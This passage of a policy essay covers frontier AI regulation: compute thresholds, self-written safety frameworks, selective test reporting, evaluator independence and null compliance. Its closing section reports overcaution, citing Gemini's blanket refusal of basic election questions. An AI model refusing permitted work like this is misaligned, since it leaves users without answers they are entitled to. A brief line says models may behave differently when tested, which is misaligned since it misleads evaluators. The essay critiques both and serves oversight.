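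California's definition, which the California Department of Technology reproduces, counts the first training run as well as later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers). Kaplan's figure also includes this later training, according to a clarification from Anthropic's side that backslashN (2026) relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

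Anthropic is a frontier developer under California's law if it has trained even one model above the threshold. But the law requires transparency reports only for frontier models, so Anthropic could release a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations without a report, however capable the model was. A company that never crossed the threshold would have no duties under the law.

Nothing suggests that Anthropic trained its models this way to avoid regulation. Computation is expensive, and Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in model abilities to better algorithms. Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework also proposes a threshold of 10²⁵, which would probably cover more of its models.

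| Rules | Threshold | Who can change it | Can the rules reach a model below it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | The legislature, after yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology | No |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 10²⁶ | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, but only upwards | No |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The European Commission, in either direction | Yes, if the Commission designates it |
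| Anthropic's proposal | 10²⁵ | Not settled; an agency would review it yearly | Perhaps later, through a threshold based on abilities |

The FRONTIER Act's threshold rule is the hardest to defend. The bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives requires officials to review the threshold at least every two years and take account of advances in algorithms and hardware. Better algorithms let developers build a dangerous model with less computation, which is a reason to lower the threshold, but the bill allows officials only to raise it.

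The drafters may have feared covering too many companies, which is a reasonable concern if training runs keep growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. But Kaplan's disclosure shows that a threshold can also cover too few models, and officials cannot correct that mistake if the law lets them adjust the threshold in only one direction.

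Moving to the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations would help for a limited time. Suppose better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 3 × 10²⁵ next year and would fall below the European threshold soon after the end of the second year.

How computation is counted also matters. A developer might use 5 × 10²⁵ operations generating training text with a large model, then 7 × 10²⁵ training a new model on that text. Under the AI Act's preamble, both count, for a total of 1.2 × 10²⁶. The American definitions do not mention computation used to generate training data, so the developer could argue that only the 7 × 10²⁵ counts.

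Computation works best as a first filter for deciding which models need further scrutiny. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using it this way, updating the thresholds, and combining them with other measures. One such measure could be a test of what the model can do. But a developer would then have to test for dangerous abilities to find out whether the law required it to test for them, and it might test lightly to avoid the requirement.

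Another candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its initial training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies set common limits based partly on it. Kaplan supports sharing such data but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, so a developer could use reinforcement learning to make a model much better at hacking without changing the loss.

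Lawmakers could instead attach the duty to the company. A law might cover the most capable models of any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI, regardless of how much computation each model used. Anthropic's proposal uses that spending figure, but only for developers that also exceed 10²⁵ operations. Spending is harder to hide than a training run, and no company would cut its total AI budget to escape a reporting duty. The rule would still miss a small firm that copied a frontier model's abilities at low cost, so the EU's power to designate individual models is still useful.

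### Writing rules that are easy to keep

SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own framework but, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, sets no particular standards for it. This rewards vague promises. A company that promises to use twenty biologists to test a model and uses three employees has broken its framework, while one that promised only "appropriate expert testing" can do the same and claim it complied.

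Companies have loosened their frameworks, though the law was probably not the cause. In April 2025, before SB 53 passed, OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards ready, and replaced it with more conditional commitments. Kaplan argued that stopping training would help nobody if competitors carried on. Competition is enough to explain the change, even though it came weeks after SB 53 took effect. SB 53 permits such changes if the company publishes them with its reasons.

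Anthropic had also separated its legal obligations from its wider aims. In December 2025 it published a compliance framework for SB 53 and said its older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. A company has good reasons to keep the two apart, since it can set more ambitious goals in a voluntary policy if missing them isn't an offence. But California may then be able to enforce only the compliance document.

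In the first prominent allegation of a breach, the watchdog group the Midas Project accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI had rated "High" for hacking ability. According to Fortune, the group argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment for a model with that rating. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had complied. Although the allegation does not prove a breach, it shows how hard enforcement becomes when the company accused of breaking a rule also wrote it, because the company can say what the rule was meant to require.

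There is still a serious argument for letting companies write these rules. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* describes an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench bad policies and acting too late can leave people exposed to serious harm. Developers hold much of the technical knowledge, so SB 53 lets them design their own practices and has them disclose the evidence. That works only if somebody checks the evidence and lawmakers later use it to write better rules. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) promises further steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight.

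SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. Under that duty, a weak framework would itself have put a developer at legal risk. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

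#### Minimum standards and licensed assessors

The FRONTIER Act offers two remedies. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for every framework and would review them each year. For the largest developers, a licensed assessor would also judge whether the framework was adequate. The minimum requirements would stop a company from satisfying the law with "appropriate expert testing" if officials wrote them precisely.

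An adequacy audit moves part of the problem to the assessor. An assessor applying for a licence would propose its own benchmarks and methods, and the department would have to find the plan adequate. This is much better than letting each developer set its own standard, since the assessor wants to keep its licence and officials need to examine only a few plans. But officials who lack the expertise to write a good biology test may also struggle to judge whether an assessor's test is good.

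The department would have to revoke the licence of an assessor that misled officials, strayed seriously from its plan or relied on obsolete methods. Officials might hesitate if few firms held licences, because revoking one would leave several developers looking for a replacement at once. American regulators faced this problem after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, leaving four large firms to audit most big companies. The bill at least requires a yearly report to Congress on how many assessors exist and whether they can meet demand.

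### Choosing the test

A company with a demanding framework can still influence its test results by giving testers little time, reporting only the better results or hiring a lenient evaluator. Models can also behave differently when they are being tested.

There is some evidence that testers get little time with new models. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test new models, compared with about six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Shorter testing is not necessarily worse, but a week of testing would miss any problem that takes two months to appear.

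Selective reporting is easy to do and hard to detect. In the biology example, a model that would substantially help 30 per cent of all biologists still has about a 24 per cent chance of passing a test with one group of twenty. If the company tests several separate groups and reports only the best result, that chance rises to about 56 per cent with three groups and about 74 per cent with five. Every number the company publishes would be accurate. The company might not consider this cheating, since it could regard the earlier groups as trial runs.

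One remedy is to make developers register each test with a regulator before running it and then report every result, as researchers who run drug trials already must. A regulator could also repeat a sample of tests without warning. For the model that helps 30 per cent of biologists, a retest with a new group of twenty would contradict the company's reassuring result about three times in four. This would not prove dishonesty, because a model that helps only 15 per cent would also fail about one time in six by chance. Officials should therefore treat a contradictory retest as a reason to investigate rather than as a violation.

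The FRONTIER Act would let the department order an assessment at any time to reproduce earlier findings, but the assessor would still have to ask the developer for access. The European Commission can test a model itself. If the model is publicly available, testers can use ordinary accounts, so the company won't know which users are testers.

#### Who picks and pays the evaluator

Most proposals let the developer choose its evaluator. Anthropic's framework warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the most lenient evaluator. It suggests that agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, especially in high-stakes cases, and that the industry could pay the evaluators from a common fund. No published case shows a frontier developer choosing an evaluator for its leniency, so the concern is about the incentive to do so.

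Pollution control provides good evidence on this incentive. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed this system for a randomly chosen group of plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. Later they also paid auditors for accuracy.

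Under the ordinary system, auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Auditors who were randomly assigned, paid from a common fund and checked by repeat measurements were about 80 per cent less likely to report a reading falsely as legal, and the plants they audited polluted less. The experiment tested these changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. AI evaluations are also harder to check, because a second technician can measure the same chimney but experts may disagree about what a biology test means. Still, the evidence for this package is stronger than for any other remedy discussed here.

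### Evaluators inside the company

Evaluators with more time and access are harder to mislead. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out a plan to embed staff from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. The embedded staff would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as the share of Anthropic's AI research done by AI.

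On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study or test AI models. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

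These arrangements address several of the problems with choosing a test. A resident evaluator can see whether a company ran five biology groups and reported only one, and can follow a model through training instead of first seeing it a week before release. But the agreements are only weeks old, and there is little evidence yet of what they have changed.

The right to redact can greatly limit what a published assessment shows. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, disclose that there were redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

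Readers therefore know METR's conclusion and that they can't check most of the reasoning. This is much more honest than omitting the evidence without saying so. But METR considered much of the redacted evidence open to several interpretations, and another expert who saw it might disagree with METR. Anthropic said the redactions protected confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a legitimate safety concern as well as a commercial one, since a detailed account of how AI accelerates research could help competitors accelerate theirs.

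A regulator could see evidence that the public can't. The FRONTIER Act would entitle the Commerce Department to unredacted assessments, and federal or participating state officials who thought a redaction too broad could ask the department to review it within 30 days. Under the voluntary arrangements, no official can overrule the company. A requested delay has a similar weakness, because a report that appears after a model's release can't inform the decision to release it.

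Anthropic compares METR's staff to resident bank examiners, but bank examiners work for a regulator and don't need the bank's invitation. Even resident examiners are not enough if nobody acts on what they find. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed in 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's review. METR's staff can report a problem to the company and the public, but can't order anyone to fix it.

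### Null compliance in New York

Since July 2023, under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer that uses certain software to screen candidates must publish a yearly independent audit of it for race and sex bias and notify applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and examine 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5 per cent) and notices from 13 (about 3 per cent).

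Those figures do not show what share of employers obeyed the law, because nobody knows how many it covered. If 60 per cent of the 391 used covered software, about 8 per cent of those had published an audit. If only 5 per cent used it, more than 90 per cent of those had. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law or was never covered by it.

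The problem comes from the law's definition, which covers software that "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. The city's rules limit this to cases where the employer relies only on the software's score, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers can use the same program on similar applicants, and the one that gives the score slightly less weight than the interview needs no audit. Each employer decides for itself whether it needs an audit, and the law gives applicants no formal way to challenge that decision.

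An employer may also have stayed silent for innocent reasons. It may never have heard of the law, may still have been looking for an auditor in a new industry, or may have sent notices by email, which the law allows. The students could see only public websites, so the study can't show how many employers deliberately avoided the law.

#### Missing audits and missing complaints

The published audits hint at selective reporting. Employment lawyers use a rule of thumb that a group's selection rate should be at least 80 per cent of the most successful group's. If software recommends half of the men and 30 per cent of the women, the ratio is 60 per cent, which may prompt an investigation. Nearly all the audits the students found had ratios above 80 per cent. Consumer Reports' *New Research* cites other work suggesting that many hiring tools fall short of that standard, and the researchers inferred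 that employers were more likely to publish favourable audits and withhold the rest.

This is an inference from a small number of audits, but companies have a clear incentive not to comply. Wright and colleagues calculate a maximum fine of $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published audit that shows bias could be used as evidence in one. Lawyers might therefore advise clients that ignoring the law is safer than obeying it. As with knowledge triggers, the duty penalises companies that look for problems and find them.

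*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules also let auditors decide how to gain access to an algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Employers usually rent the software from a vendor, and neither they nor their auditors typically have direct access to the software's internal workings or training data.

Enforcement was weak too. The duty to audit is proactive, but the city department responsible acts on complaints, so enforcement is reactive in practice. Applicants rejected by the software seldom know that it played any part. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaint when they published their study.

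DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller called the department's enforcement "ineffective". The audit criticised how the city handled complaints and found that about three-quarters of test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. It also found the city's compliance reviews inaccurate. The department had checked 32 employers and found one problem, but the state's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same employers. So an inspector who searched properly could detect part of what looked like null compliance.

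#### The same problem in frontier law

Frontier laws can produce null compliance because developers keep training computation private. If a developer releases a powerful model in California without a transparency report, it may have broken the law, or the model may fall below the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Until Kaplan's disclosure, outsiders who estimated the computation behind Claude models typically guessed too high and might have wrongly suspected a breach. Estimates that are too low would let a real breach go unnoticed.

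California's law partly addresses the difficulty of verifying which developers it covers. Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, and it must consider whether someone other than the developer can verify who is covered. The recommendations do not bind the legislature. Outsiders could check a spending threshold more easily than a computation threshold, at least for companies that publish accounts.

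Lawmakers could also require companies to explain why they are not covered. They could have any firm that sells a general-purpose model and has more than, say, $100 million in revenue file a one-page statement that gives the model's training computation to the nearest power of ten or cites the exemption it relies on. New York could require any employer that uses hiring software to state how much weight it gives the score. Posting nothing would then be a violation in itself, and a regulator could check a sample of the statements against invoices for computing power or records of hiring decisions.

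Penalties for false statements would give these declarations force. The FRONTIER Act forbids developers from knowingly making an inaccurate statement in a transparency report, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, and sets fines of up to $1 million for each day a violation continues. But a company that considers a model exempt files no report, so it has made no statement to penalize. Anthropic's proposal for a yearly certificate of compliance has the same gap, because only covered developers would sign one.

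These penalties deter lies but do little to improve weak promises. They wouldn't apply to a company that truthfully reports a two-hour test by three employees. They also wouldn't deter a company that prefers not to know what a test would show, as Wright and colleagues suspect some employers do, so a duty to run the test has to come first.

### Measures that look good

A proactive duty can also lead to a visible measure that does very little. The New York audit can be such a measure even when an employer publishes it. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that the law does not require employers to act if an audit reveals a disparity. An employer could therefore publish a ratio of 60 per cent, keep using the software and comply with the city's law, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

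*Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), by the former Meta engineer Arturo Béjar with academic researchers and child-safety groups, tested 47 safety features that Meta had announced for teenagers on Instagram. Eight worked as advertised, nine reduced harm but had limitations, and the other 30 were ineffective or no longer available. A regulator that counted the features without testing them would have credited Meta with all 47. Meta said the report misrepresented its tools, and the groups behind it campaign for stricter rules, so their ratings deserve some caution.

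Counting safeguards is tempting because it is easy and objective. An inspector can confirm in a minute that an image editor has a filter, while finding out how often the filter fails may take thousands of attempts. Offlimits cast doubt on xAI's safeguards in Amsterdam with one photograph, but one successful attempt is little evidence of how often they fail. A regulator would learn more by testing every company's product each month with the same large set of requests and publishing how many each product failed to block. It would have to change the requests often, or developers might train their filters on the test and leave other requests unblocked.

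#### Blocking too much

A company can also satisfy a regulator by refusing almost everything in a sensitive area. This lowers some risk, but the benefit is often far smaller than the loss to users, and few officials will object. In March 2024 Google began restricting the election questions that its Gemini chatbot would answer, citing "an abundance of caution". A year later the chatbot was still refusing to answer some basic questions about politics, including who held office. Voters could find the answers elsewhere in seconds, so the refusals probably protected few of them from misinformation. But refusing to discuss elections does keep a chatbot from embarrassing its maker with false statements about them.

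Google was probably worried about real mistakes, and no law required the restriction. A company can therefore find blanket refusal attractive even without the threat of a fine. Liability would strengthen that preference, as the earlier calculation of filter thresholds showed.

The FRONTIER Act's weighing of benefits against catastrophic risk would not prevent this, because a model that refused every question about biology could still pass if its risk was close to zero. Assessors could ask whether a more precise filter would let the model answer many more questions while keeping the risk nearly as low, but the bill does not require them to.

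The monthly test could catch both failures if it included harmless requests. A regulator might send the image editor 1,000 requests to undress somebody and 10,000 ordinary ones, and publish how many of each the editor refused. An editor that refused everything would score perfectly on the first set and as badly as possible on the second, and its customers could see both scores.
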